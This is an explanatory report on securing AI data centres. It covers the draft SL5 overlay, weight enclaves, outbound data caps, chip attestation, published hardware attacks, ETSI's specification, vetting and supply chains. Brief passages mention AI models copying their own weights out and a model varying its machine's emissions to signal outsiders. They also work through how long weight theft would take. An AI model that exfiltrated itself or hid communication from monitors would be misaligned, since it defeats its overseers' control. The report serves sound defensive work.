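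General standards do mention firmware. Control SI-7 in SP 800-53, for example, deals with detecting unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. But operators depend on the manufacturer for the means to check a chip's firmware, and only a few companies make the hardware that AI clusters need. The foundation argues that this gives buyers little leverage to demand better security. Hardware buyers and makers are working on common requirements and audits through the Open Compute Project, an industry group, but Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes these as a guide for product design, not a formal certification.

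### Checkpoints, alarms and stray signals

Guo and Tomlinson treat checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from failures, and recommend combining them with a technique that recalculates only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed. They call for security requirements for "intermediate data" but don't discuss the theft of checkpoints. The foundation is more concerned that someone could steal or alter checkpoints, and advises operators to guard checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems. A company that classified checkpoints as routine backups could comply with a general standard and still give too many people access to them.

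Detection is difficult partly for the same reasons as network inspection. Guo and Tomlinson add that conventional audits examine a system at one moment, while data and models in an AI data centre change continually. They want automatic logging every time data is touched, and records that trace the data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. The logging would have to keep up with the cluster without using much of its capacity.

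On an office network, the security team can usually disconnect a suspicious machine and investigate, but disconnecting a server during training may halt thousands of others. The foundation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to respond to an alarm. It recommends agreeing on a vocabulary for AI incidents and preparing plans for weight theft, altered checkpoints and sabotaged training data.

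Government agencies have since filled part of this gap. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the practices in October 2026, with references to CSF 2.0. They cover an agent that copies its own weights, but theft of those weights by a person falls under ordinary incident-response guidance. NIST plans to adapt that guidance to AI too, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

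Emanations are faint signals from electronic equipment, from which a well-equipped attacker nearby may be able to recover information. They matter mostly to developers who fear intelligence agencies. The foundation found that data centre standards rarely require adequate protection outside classified settings, where rules such as the US intelligence community's ICD 705 apply. SP 800-53 has a control for this, PE-19, but NIST left it out of all three baselines. Even the draft SL5 overlay hasn't settled the details, and Thiergart and colleagues list how much shielding racks need as an open question.

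### Shared and faulty hardware

The foundation's restriction to one owner and one tenant removes a class of problems that Guo and Tomlinson examine. Data centres often rent virtual machines on the same physical hardware to different customers, sometimes splitting a single accelerator between them. A malicious customer might break out of its virtual machine and reach the host, or infer another customer's data from side effects such as timing. It could also monopolise shared resources or run workloads designed to strain the power and cooling.

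Silent data corruption can occur without an attacker. Security controls for integrity generally look for unauthorised changes, for example by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with an earlier one. If a defective chip makes an arithmetic error before the system saves the file, the fingerprint will match the wrong result and the check won't detect the error. Guo and Tomlinson suggest testing chips proactively, adding software checks and keeping redundant data, and cite Google as combining several of these methods.

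### Adapt the existing controls, or replace them?

Neither analysis concludes that AI data centres need an entirely new standard. The foundation says its findings do not make existing standards "wrong or insufficient", since those standards work in the environments they were written for. It recommends documenting where accelerator networks and management systems need a different interpretation of SP 800-53 or a substitute control. Guo and Tomlinson likewise intend to build on the supercomputer overlay.

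The think tank IFP (2025) proposed adapting CMMC Level 3, FedRAMP's high level and NIST's standards into requirements for the most advanced AI sites that receive federal help. NIST also built on existing standards in its draft Cyber AI Profile. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile adds AI priorities to CSF 2.0 and replaces no existing framework. Adapting existing standards lets an operator keep its trained staff, its assessors and most of its paperwork.

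The argument is convincing for gaps that come from vague wording or a poor choice of baseline. For example, SP 800-53 already has a control, SC-4, against unintended transfers of information through shared resources, so an overlay only needs to state that operators must clear leftover data from accelerator memory between customers. An overlay can also name checkpoints as critical assets, give the management plane the strictest protection and add the missing control on emanations.

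Adapting existing controls works less well where they address a different problem. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) gives two examples, poisoned training data and hidden behaviours planted in a model. Encryption and access controls do little about a harmful document that a developer collects from a public website and adds to the training data through the proper channels. The developer needs to filter the data, which existing measures don't cover well.

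The supercomputer overlay uses a moderate baseline, so an AI overlay modelled on it would also need to add defences against insiders and advanced persistent threats. The hardware that connects accelerators lacks an inspection point, and an overlay cannot supply one. An overlay can require substitutes, such as tighter control over which servers may join the network, but anything better depends on the companies that design the chips and switches.

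## What should a standard require of networks, chips and firmware?

If nobody can inspect the traffic between accelerators, a standard can still restrict which machines join that network, what code they run and how much data can leave, as the draft SL5 overlay does. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research. They expect the best models to become more valuable for internal research than for serving customers, so they describe a network with no public service on it.

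### A closed network with enclaves inside it

A developer at SL5 would build, train and use its covered models on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can include offices and several data centres, as long as every site meets the same requirements and encrypts its links to the others.

The developer still has to bring in training data and software. New data first goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where software screens it for adversarial content and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so the air gap doesn't solve data poisoning.

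This network contains weight enclaves, smaller groups of isolated machines. Only these machines can access the covered weights directly. Training, answering requests, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and research into a model's inner workings take place there. A researcher elsewhere on the network can send the model a question and receive an answer, but can't open the weight file.

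An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Machines check the signature to confirm that the code hasn't changed since it was signed. An intruder with a stolen login therefore can't run a copying program, unless a flaw in approved software or a dishonest approver makes that possible.

This rule is inconvenient for researchers, because nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A researcher who wants to examine the weights in a new way must first get each script tested and signed. The draft limits the inconvenience by allowing faster experimentation elsewhere on the closed network. AI models can write and run their own experiments there, on confined machines with few privileges and no direct access to the covered weights.

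Links between sites pass outside the developer's buildings, where someone could tap them. The draft requires at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers at each connection, one after the other, so that a flaw in one company's device doesn't expose the traffic. The US National Security Agency has a similar "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products. The draft also requires each device to be validated to Level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment.

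Two devices in series are less reliable than one, because the link goes down if either stops passing traffic. The draft leaves open how to provide backups. A more serious open question is whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryptors.

The rules for enclaves are stricter still. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. If the developer wants to move more data out of an enclave than its outbound limit allows, it has to carry the data on encrypted drives. These rules conflict with spreading one training run across several sites, because the accelerators in a normal run exchange gradients constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, training in which sites exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. They acknowledge that their rule may make training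 across sites infeasible.

### How a cap on outbound data works

A hardware device limits how fast data can leave each enclave. An intruder who controls all the software inside can't raise the limit, and the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. The limit also applies to a model that tries to copy its own weights out.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the answers that legitimately leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a specific limit, and ask each organisation to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file in bits divided by the outbound limit in bits per second.

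In the earlier example, one trillion weights at one byte each take up 8 × 10¹² bits. Suppose each token in an answer takes 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 tokens.

| Outbound limit | Tokens the model can send per second | Time to send the weights | Time after fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 62,500 | 93 days | 23 days |
| 160 megabits per second | 10 million | 14 hours | 3.5 hours |
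| 1 gigabit per second | 62.5 million | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

With a limit of one megabit per second, the model could send 1,250 answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second, which is faster than people read. That could be enough for a research staff. A public service that sends 10 million tokens per second would need a limit of 160 megabits per second, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights overnight.

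A popular service has this problem whatever the limit. The weight file is as large as 500 billion output tokens, so any connection that can carry that many tokens can carry the weights in the same time. The internal system in the first row would need three months at full capacity to send that much data, while the public service in the second row sends it in 14 hours. A cap therefore suits internal use much better than mass service.

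A thief willing to accept a less accurate model might compress the weights to steal them faster. Storing each weight in two bits instead of eight makes the file four times smaller. The developer can partly offset this by compressing legitimate answers and lowering the limit on outgoing data. It can also send less out of the enclave. The draft suggests removing the intermediate text that a model generates while reasoning, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a high-level plan that a less capable model then carries out.

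The times in the table also assume that the thief uses the entire connection, which would block all legitimate answers and probably attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid notice would need about two and a half years at one megabit per second, but only six days at 160. But a thief with access to ten enclaves holding the same model could take a different tenth of the file from each. At one megabit per second per enclave, the theft would take nine days instead of 93. The draft's limit applies to individual enclaves, so a standard based on it should also limit the combined output of all enclaves with copies of the same model.

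A delay helps only if the developer discovers the theft in time or the model loses its value before the thief has the whole file. The draft therefore adds monitoring of how much data leaves and where it goes. The underlying NIST control, SC-7(10), also requires regular exfiltration tests. An assessor could ask the developer to try sending out a dummy file and measure how long it takes.

The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Since the draft calls for developers to use encrypted drives for large transfers, protecting those drives and their keys matters as much as the cap. The cap also can't stop distillation, which uses only answers the model was allowed to send.

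### What the chip has to do itself

Accelerators need decrypted weights, so chips and their firmware have to protect data that network controls can't. In a report on hardware-enabled security, NIST describes the physical platform as the first layer of protection, which helps ensure that the layers above it can be trusted.

| Protection | How it works | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | A small part of the chip holds keys and starting code that nobody should be able to change after manufacture | Software that impersonates the chip or replaces its first instructions |
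| Secure boot | Each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next before running it | Altered firmware |
| Attestation | The chip signs a record of its identity and firmware, which a remote computer checks | Sending weights to a fake or modified machine |
| Memory isolation | The chip stops the rest of the server from reading parts of its memory | A compromised operating system or administrator |
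| Encrypted links | Accelerators encrypt the data they send each other | Taps on the connections between chips |
| Confidential computing | The hardware keeps data in a protected area while processing it | The machine's operator, and other customers on the same machine |

These protections work together when a storage server sends weights to an accelerator. The accelerator starts up, checks its firmware and signs a record of what it is running. The storage server compares the record with a list of approved versions and sends the encrypted weights only if they match. Before decrypting them, the accelerator blocks access from the host, meaning the main processor and operating system of the accelerator's own server. It does its calculations and encrypts whatever has to leave before giving the host access again, so the host cannot read the weights at any stage.

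Attestation shows which firmware a machine is running but not whether that firmware is free of flaws. Secure boot will likewise accept a signed version with an undiscovered vulnerability. A standard that requires these protections also needs rules for removing old versions from the approved list.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, current accelerators don't fully meet the draft's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a weakness in that processor can also expose the accelerator. The draft requires the accelerator to control its own memory in a way that even an administrator with full access to the host can't override.

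Current products also lack protection against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which someone combines individually permitted operations to leak the weights. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to allow only approved sequences of operations. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and doesn't require users to trust the main processor. Another remedy is to merge operations into larger programs and check that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it may complicate the developer's software. The draft leaves open whether either remedy would work for ordinary training and research.

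Chip makers have to include most of these features before they send a final design to the factory, so developers need to state their requirements years before they buy. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The draft calls for the buyer to test a sample of the delivered chips to confirm that the host can't read isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

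### Attacks on protected memory

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far to trust these protections. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attacked trusted execution environments, the protected areas that confidential computing relies on.

Researchers attached a device to a server's memory to observe the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). They recovered secret keys from protected environments made by Intel and AMD, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Some of the machines were fully updated and had trusted status. With a signing key, an attacker can convince a customer that an unprotected machine is protected. The researchers showed that this also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, because an attacker could run AI workloads there without the promised protection.

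One main cause is how these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, as long as the key hasn't changed. Someone who observes the memory can learn from the repetition without knowing the key. The same weakness contributed to Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025. Fixing the weakness requires new hardware in the processor. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted attacks of this kind because its encryption changed with every write.

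Intel (2025) restated that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its product's protection, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for the same reason. These statements support Thiergart and colleagues' claim that commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attack. SL5 requires tamper protection for accelerators wherever they handle unencrypted data, so a purchaser can't assume that a product sold for confidential computing meets that level.

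The risk from TEE.fail depends on who controls the building. An attacker has to install a device on the machine, which *TEE Anchor* notes is harder in a closely guarded data centre. A developer that keeps its weights in its own guarded building is therefore less exposed. A developer that rents machines may rely on attestation to protect it from the building's operator, whose staff have the access the attack requires. A standard should therefore accept attestation only with evidence about where the machine is and who can reach it. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar mitigation, which adds an organisation's endorsement to what the hardware reports.

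*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors by exploiting flaws in their built-in security processor. Good physical security would not have stopped it. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from this seed and the firmware version. Anyone who has the seed can therefore make a machine with old, vulnerable firmware appear up to date, so checking for the latest version no longer helps.

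This result concerns only one generation of processors, but it shows that a requirement to "use attestation" is too general. A standard should require each organisation to list the processor models whose attestations it accepts, and to stop trusting a model within a set time after its root secrets leak. Dropping a model could be expensive for a data centre with thousands of affected machines, because the operator might have to replace the processors or move sensitive work elsewhere.

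### Attacks from a program on the GPU

Other researchers have attacked GPU memory with a technique called Rowhammer. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells can disturb neighbouring rows and change bits it has no permission to write. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

Later work went from corrupting data to taking control of the machine. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how changing the tables that control access to GPU memory lets an attacker read and write all of it. The attacker can then steal data, secretly alter code or gain full privileges on the server's main processor. According to The Hacker News (2026), two other attacks published at about the same time, GDDRHammer and GeForge, can also reach the main processor's memory.

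One defence against such attacks is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which server memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that it is off by default in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. Turning it on blocks GeForge but not GPUBreach, which corrupts data that NVIDIA's driver trusts and then exploits bugs in the driver. A standard should therefore require the IOMMU to be turned on, but also treat the GPU as a possible source of attacks on the host. The draft SL5 rule on hardware separation mainly addresses the opposite danger, a compromised host that tries to read the accelerator's memory.

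NVIDIA has recommended error correction, which detects and repairs some changed bits. Tom's Hardware points out that it reduces available memory, slows the GPU and isn't available on every model. *GPUThor* (2026) described Rowhammer attacks on GPUs that have error correction. Error correction remains useful, especially against accidental errors, but a standard shouldn't rely on it alone to prevent Rowhammer attacks.

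These attacks don't require administrator access, but the attacker must be able to run a program on the GPU. The attacker could be a customer who shares the GPU with the victim, or an ordinary user of a machine that only one organisation uses. A weight enclave would block both routes unless the attacker got malicious code approved, because it runs only signed software and excludes interactive coding. This is a good reason to adopt the signed-code rule even at companies that don't aim for SL5. At a shared data centre, where customers have to run their own code, the operator can instead keep different customers off the same GPU. An intruder who had taken over one customer's account could still try to gain further access to the machine.

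The successful attacks were all on GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with this memory and found most of them vulnerable, but couldn't compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. Guo and Tomlinson note that accelerators in AI data centres often use high-bandwidth memory. The attacks on GDDR6 don't show whether high-bandwidth memory is vulnerable too. A standard could require manufacturers to provide Rowhammer test results for each type of memory they sell.

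### Firmware outside the accelerator

A developer could buy secure accelerators and still put them in a server with weak management firmware. NVIDIA's researchers, for example, found flaws in baseboard management controllers. The SL5 draft gives detailed rules for the accelerator's firmware. The accelerator must reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if someone with full access to the host tries to install it. For other components, the draft mostly relies on existing government requirements for checking that they start up correctly, so a company that adopted only the new SL5 controls would miss those requirements.

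A standard should require signed updates and start-up checks for management controllers, network cards and storage devices as well as accelerators. It should also require a way to restore each component's firmware from a trusted copy. A signed update can still contain vulnerabilities, so the operator also needs to isolate the management network and install security fixes quickly.

### How the European specification compares

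ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is broader and less demanding. ETSI is a European standards organisation, and its specification, TS 104 033, covers computing platforms in data centres and at smaller sites near users. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a security baseline for platforms that host AI training and inference (using a finished model to answer requests). Such a platform may serve many customers over the internet, so it can't be completely isolated.

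| Subject | SL5 draft | ETSI TS 104 033 |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Internal work on a developer's most sensitive models | AI platforms in general, including shared ones |
| Outside connections | Prohibited | Allowed for authenticated and authorised parties |
| Secure boot | Required for accelerators | Required for the platform |
| Data between the main processor and accelerator | Encryption, with the host locked out during processing | Encryption, isolation or both recommended |
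| Outbound data | Hardware cap around each enclave | No cap, but monitoring and control of abnormal traffic recommended |
| Customers who share an accelerator | Not a concern of version 0.1 | Isolation required, preferably in hardware |
| Recovery of an interrupted training run | Not in version 0.1 | Required when the platform trains models |

ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so an assessor can demand only what is marked "shall". A platform must use secure boot, disable physical debugging ports after manufacture and prevent remote logins to accounts with full administrator privileges. It must also process models and datasets in isolated environments and keep each customer's resources separate. The specification also applies ETSI's baseline for connected consumer devices, which covers general matters such as software updates and vulnerability reports.

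ETSI recommends but does not require several measures that directly protect model weights, so a platform could omit them and still meet every "shall" requirement. One is hardware-bound decryption, which allows only a designated accelerator to decrypt a particular model. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it on another machine. Another is for platforms to verify a model before running it, to detect changes to the weights.

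ETSI requires some services but makes most of their features optional. For example, a platform has to offer protected storage for AI-related logs and restrict who can access them, but ETSI only recommends that the service prevent changes to the logs or make those changes detectable. A platform could therefore comply fully and still let an insider with legitimate access alter the record of a theft.

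ETSI covers some problems that the SL5 draft leaves to other documents or later versions. It requires a training platform to detect faults in chips, servers and the network, and to resume the run after recovering. It also recommends a "model bill of materials", a record of how a developer trained a model, with cryptographic protection against tampering. ETSI further recommends a service that checks users' requests for attacks, including attempts to copy a model through its answers. A public AI service needs such a defence because an outbound cap would provide very little protection.

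The rules on physical access would not necessarily have prevented TEE.fail, in which researchers observed the connection between a processor and its memory. Disabling a debugging port would leave that connection exposed. ETSI usefully requires platforms to allow only authorised access through physical interfaces, but it doesn't specifically require memory encryption that would resist such an attack.

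ETSI covers confidential computing in an annex it labels informative, so following it is voluntary. In the annex's procedure, the main processor first sets up its own protected environment, then requests that the accelerator do the same and checks the accelerator's report. The two can optionally agree on a key to encrypt their traffic. Because the main processor controls the whole procedure, a platform could follow it exactly and still depend on the kind of processor protection that TEE.fail defeated.

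## What should it require of buildings, staff and suppliers?

Many controls on chips and networks fail if an attacker gets physical access to the hardware. The TEE.fail attack required attaching a device to a server, and a cap on outbound data can't stop someone from walking out with a drive. NIST's draft on AI data centres leaves such matters to a separate effort, but the draft SL5 overlay covers buildings, staff and suppliers, largely by borrowing rules that the US government wrote for classified information.

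### Rooms for classified intelligence

Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705, took effect in 2010. It governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US officials and contractors handle especially restricted intelligence. Its companion standards cover walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and electronic leakage.

Thiergart and colleagues apply part of ICD 705 to AI sites by dividing them into red and black zones. Any machine with a network connection to covered models or related secrets must be in a red zone, even a researcher's terminal in an office hundreds of miles from the data centre. A black zone can be in the same building, but it has no network path to the protected information.

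The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they can't open and must block radio signals and light. People enter through mantraps, small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop an intruder from following an employee inside. Staff can't use wireless devices, cameras or microphones in the zone, which rules out video meetings.

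Some of these rules do little to protect model weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to leak through speech. They matter more for research ideas, which RAND notes can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The draft therefore lets a developer choose which parts of ICD 705 to apply, depending on whether it is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and theft of algorithms. It doesn't list which rules belong to which choice, so two sites with quite differently built walls could both claim to follow it.

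Alarm sensors cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock sensitive material in approved containers, and within five minutes if staff leave it out. Running servers can't be locked in a safe at night, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to a data hall. An intruder could pull out a drive in less than five minutes, so the stored weights also need encryption.

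Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a red zone must run through hardened conduits or alarmed carriers. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic between buildings.

Thiergart and colleagues depart most from government practice by having the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the site. That person's employer loses money while the site stays closed. The draft lists as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

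### Signals that leak from equipment

TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on emanations, the stray signals from electronic equipment. The draft requires radio shielding around each red zone, and power conditioning so that nobody can learn secrets from fluctuations on the power line. Racks in weight enclaves need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

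This protection matters mainly for cryptographic keys. If an attacker outside the building could recover one bit per second, copying a one-terabyte weight file would take about 250,000 years, but copying a 256-bit key would take less than five minutes, and the key might unlock a stolen copy of the file. Another reason for the second shield, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced AI model might vary a machine's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

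It is hard to say how much shielding is enough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, consulted 21 experts on computer and hardware security. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* concludes that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions. Independent researchers struggle to check this because manufacturers keep the designs secret. The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, which is awkward because IAPS also notes that it is simpler and cheaper to build protection in from the start than to add it later.

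### Power and cooling

Small industrial computers, which engineers call operational technology, control a data centre's pumps, chillers and electrical switches. Accelerators turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so if the coolant stops flowing, they slow down and then switch off to prevent damage. An attacker who controls the cooling can therefore halt a training run without accessing a server. If the attacker also disables leak alarms or overrides safety limits, the equipment may be damaged, and replacing it takes much longer than reloading a checkpoint.

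Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft treats power mainly as a source of leaked signals. It has no specific rules for the computers that run the cooling and power equipment. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't decided how far to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression of different red zones. If two zones depend on one cooling plant, a single attack on it can stop both. In the meantime, operators can use NIST's general guide to operational technology, SP 800-82, which includes its own overlay for SP 800-53.

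A standard for AI sites should at least keep these control systems on a separate network from the offices and the training cluster. Equipment suppliers often want remote access for maintenance. The operator should open that connection only when needed and monitor what the suppliers do. Safety cut-offs should respond directly to heat or pressure, regardless of commands from the control software. An assessor could test part of this by disconnecting the control computers and checking that staff can keep the cooling running by hand.

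Cooling also makes a red zone harder to build. Every pipe, duct and power cable that passes through the wall has to preserve the barrier, and a hall full of accelerators needs far more of them than a room of analysts does. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705, possibly with overlays for AI data centres.

### Five levels of staff

The draft assigns every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. US agencies use three levels for national security positions, based on the damage the holder could do, according to *§ 1400.201 Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

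| Level | Vetting | What the employee agrees to | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-2 | Background form and checks | Same as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | More intensive |
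| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the candidate and referees | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person rules | More intensive again |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, with screening repeated every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for weight custodians and restrictions after leaving | Close monitoring of work on restricted systems |

The background form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearances. The company also repeats the screening when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern.

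Even at SenL-5, an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service just after a check might not be checked again for more than a year. Monitoring therefore has to catch much of what the checks miss. The draft calls for an insider-threat programme that combines information from the security, legal and human resources teams and can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. NIST says that long-running disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, but warns that using personnel records to look for such signs raises privacy concerns.

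A trained agent, however, would try to seem content. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concedes that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. It suggests that developers report how they check candidates for high-risk jobs and every case in which staff broke security rules, whether or not they meant harm. A company with no recorded violations may have poor records, so an outsider would need to read those figures carefully.

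### Two people in the room

Two-person rules limit the damage when vetting fails. Besides the two approvals for operations on weights, the draft requires two authorised people in a red zone at all times. SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do.

Staff will often need to go inside to replace failed hardware. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week, so with 40-hour weeks a site would need at least nine SenL-5 employees for this alone, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

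The rule is even harder to apply to offices. Every terminal on the SL5 network has to be in a red zone, so a researcher without SenL-5 would need an escort all day, even at a terminal with no direct access to weights. The developer could promote most of its researchers to SenL-5, but that level is meant for people who look after the weights, and some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to them. A more workable version would let researchers at lower levels enter office red zones unescorted and keep the SenL-5 rule for rooms that contain weight enclaves.

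Pairing people protects best against someone acting alone. Suppose two of a site's 50 custodians work for the same foreign service. There are 1,225 possible pairs, so if each shift's pair is drawn at random, the two are unlikely to work together on any given shift. With three shifts a day, though, they would be paired about once every 13 months on average. Rotation stops them from choosing when they work together, but other controls still have to work when they are paired by chance.

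### What a private employer can't do

Thiergart and colleagues describe their system as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but don't claim it is strong enough for SL5. A company can copy the government's form, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's name. Lying to a federal investigator is a crime, whereas a candidate who lies to a company mostly risks losing the job.

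Employment law also limits private vetting. Some US intelligence jobs require a polygraph test, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from using one. Federal law generally prevents them from rejecting a candidate because of national origin. California voids most agreements that stop former employees from joining a competitor, which could weaken the restrictions that SenL-5 staff accept. The draft questions how much monitoring is feasible under California's privacy and background-check laws and Illinois's biometric data law, which requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans.

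A developer can't obtain security clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and a job that requires access to classified information. Model weights are usually trade secrets rather than classified information, so guarding them doesn't meet the second condition. Clearances also generally go only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. The draft also leaves open how to screen those researchers to an equivalent standard.

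The draft suggests that companies may need help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. A classified contract would help only with employees whose work on it requires clearance. Officials could share information to warn a company about a suspected agent, but they might not want to reveal what they know, and the applicant might have no way to challenge a mistake. A new law could allow deeper checks and provide a right of appeal, but it would extend government vetting to people who don't work for the government.

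*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other fields. It lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas where companies and governments should cooperate. It also points out that developers have limited access to classified threat information, so a company may not know which approaches from foreign intelligence services to look for.

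### Checking hardware before it arrives

NIST SP 800-161 is a guide to managing security risks from suppliers, and some federal contracts require companies to follow it. The SL5 draft relies on it for most of its hardware rules. A developer first lists its direct suppliers, what each provides and how critical it is. The developer then continuously assesses the suppliers for security, quality and trustworthiness. NIST's version of this review also covers whether a foreign owner could influence the supplier.

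Contracts pass the same duties on to subcontractors. The draft extends the developer's checks to its suppliers' suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth tiers. This is difficult because the developer has no contract with a company that far down the supply chain and may not know its name. The developer depends on each supplier to pass on the requirements and report honestly.

The draft recommends buying accelerators from approved manufacturers and checking where the parts came from. Developers should inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. Supplier employees who work on critical components also receive a sensitivity level. A chip maker must guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since a backdoor added then could bypass every other protection.

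Inspection is better at finding bad batches than targeted tampering. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 accelerators and inspects 1,000 at random. If 1% are counterfeit, the sample will almost certainly include some. If an intelligence service has altered only ten, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and the inspector still has to recognise the change. Secure packaging, tracked deliveries and short storage times would give the attacker fewer chances to alter the hardware.

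The draft also recommends using several suppliers for critical components where the market allows. For accelerators, this mainly protects availability, since production can continue if one company stops delivering. It may not protect the weights. With two encryption devices in series, traffic leaks only if both fail. But two brands of accelerator work side by side and each handles decrypted weights, so a backdoor in either could be enough to leak them. Supplier diversity is therefore a good rule for spare parts and encryption devices, but developers should be careful about adding a second accelerator brand to keep weights secret.

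US companies that work for the government can use its Trusted Foundry programme for some chips. Other private companies can't, so the draft relies on government cooperation here too.

### Components made in China

AI data centres depend on some components made in China. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation, and considers Chinese-made products especially risky. Separately, it argues that China could cut off supplies. IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies and then move production to more trusted countries.

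The supply argument is easier to act on than the tampering argument, because a government can count how many transformers or pumps come from one country. The risk of tampering depends on who has access to a product and whether the buyer would notice a change. IAPS acknowledges that products made elsewhere may be vulnerable too. A factory in a friendly country can still buy parts from China or employ someone who has taken a bribe, so moving production wouldn't remove the need for inspection.

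In August 2026, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* reported that US agencies were banning certain foreign-made equipment used in data centres. Its example was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable national security risk. The FCC generally won't authorise new models of listed equipment for sale in the United States. The list can keep a distrusted company's network equipment out of a new site, but it isn't designed to cover pumps or transformers, and it can't reveal tampering with an approved product.

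IAPS proposes that the US Commerce Department use its rules on foreign information technology to restrict risky components. It also proposes discouraging foreign data centres from using these components through the export licences they need for advanced US chips. A site-level standard could support both measures by requiring operators to record the country of manufacture for power, cooling and network equipment as well as for chips.

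### Training data as a supply

The SL5 draft also requires training data to pass through its staging area before entering the closed network. The same applies to prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and anything else an AI model might read. Some attackers write malicious code to deceive the models that developers use to review software.

Web pages can't be checked the way a buyer checks a chip, because they have no specification to compare them with. Reliable detection of malicious content is still an unsolved research problem, so Thiergart and colleagues require developers to invest in solving it. However, an assessor would struggle to say how much investment is enough.

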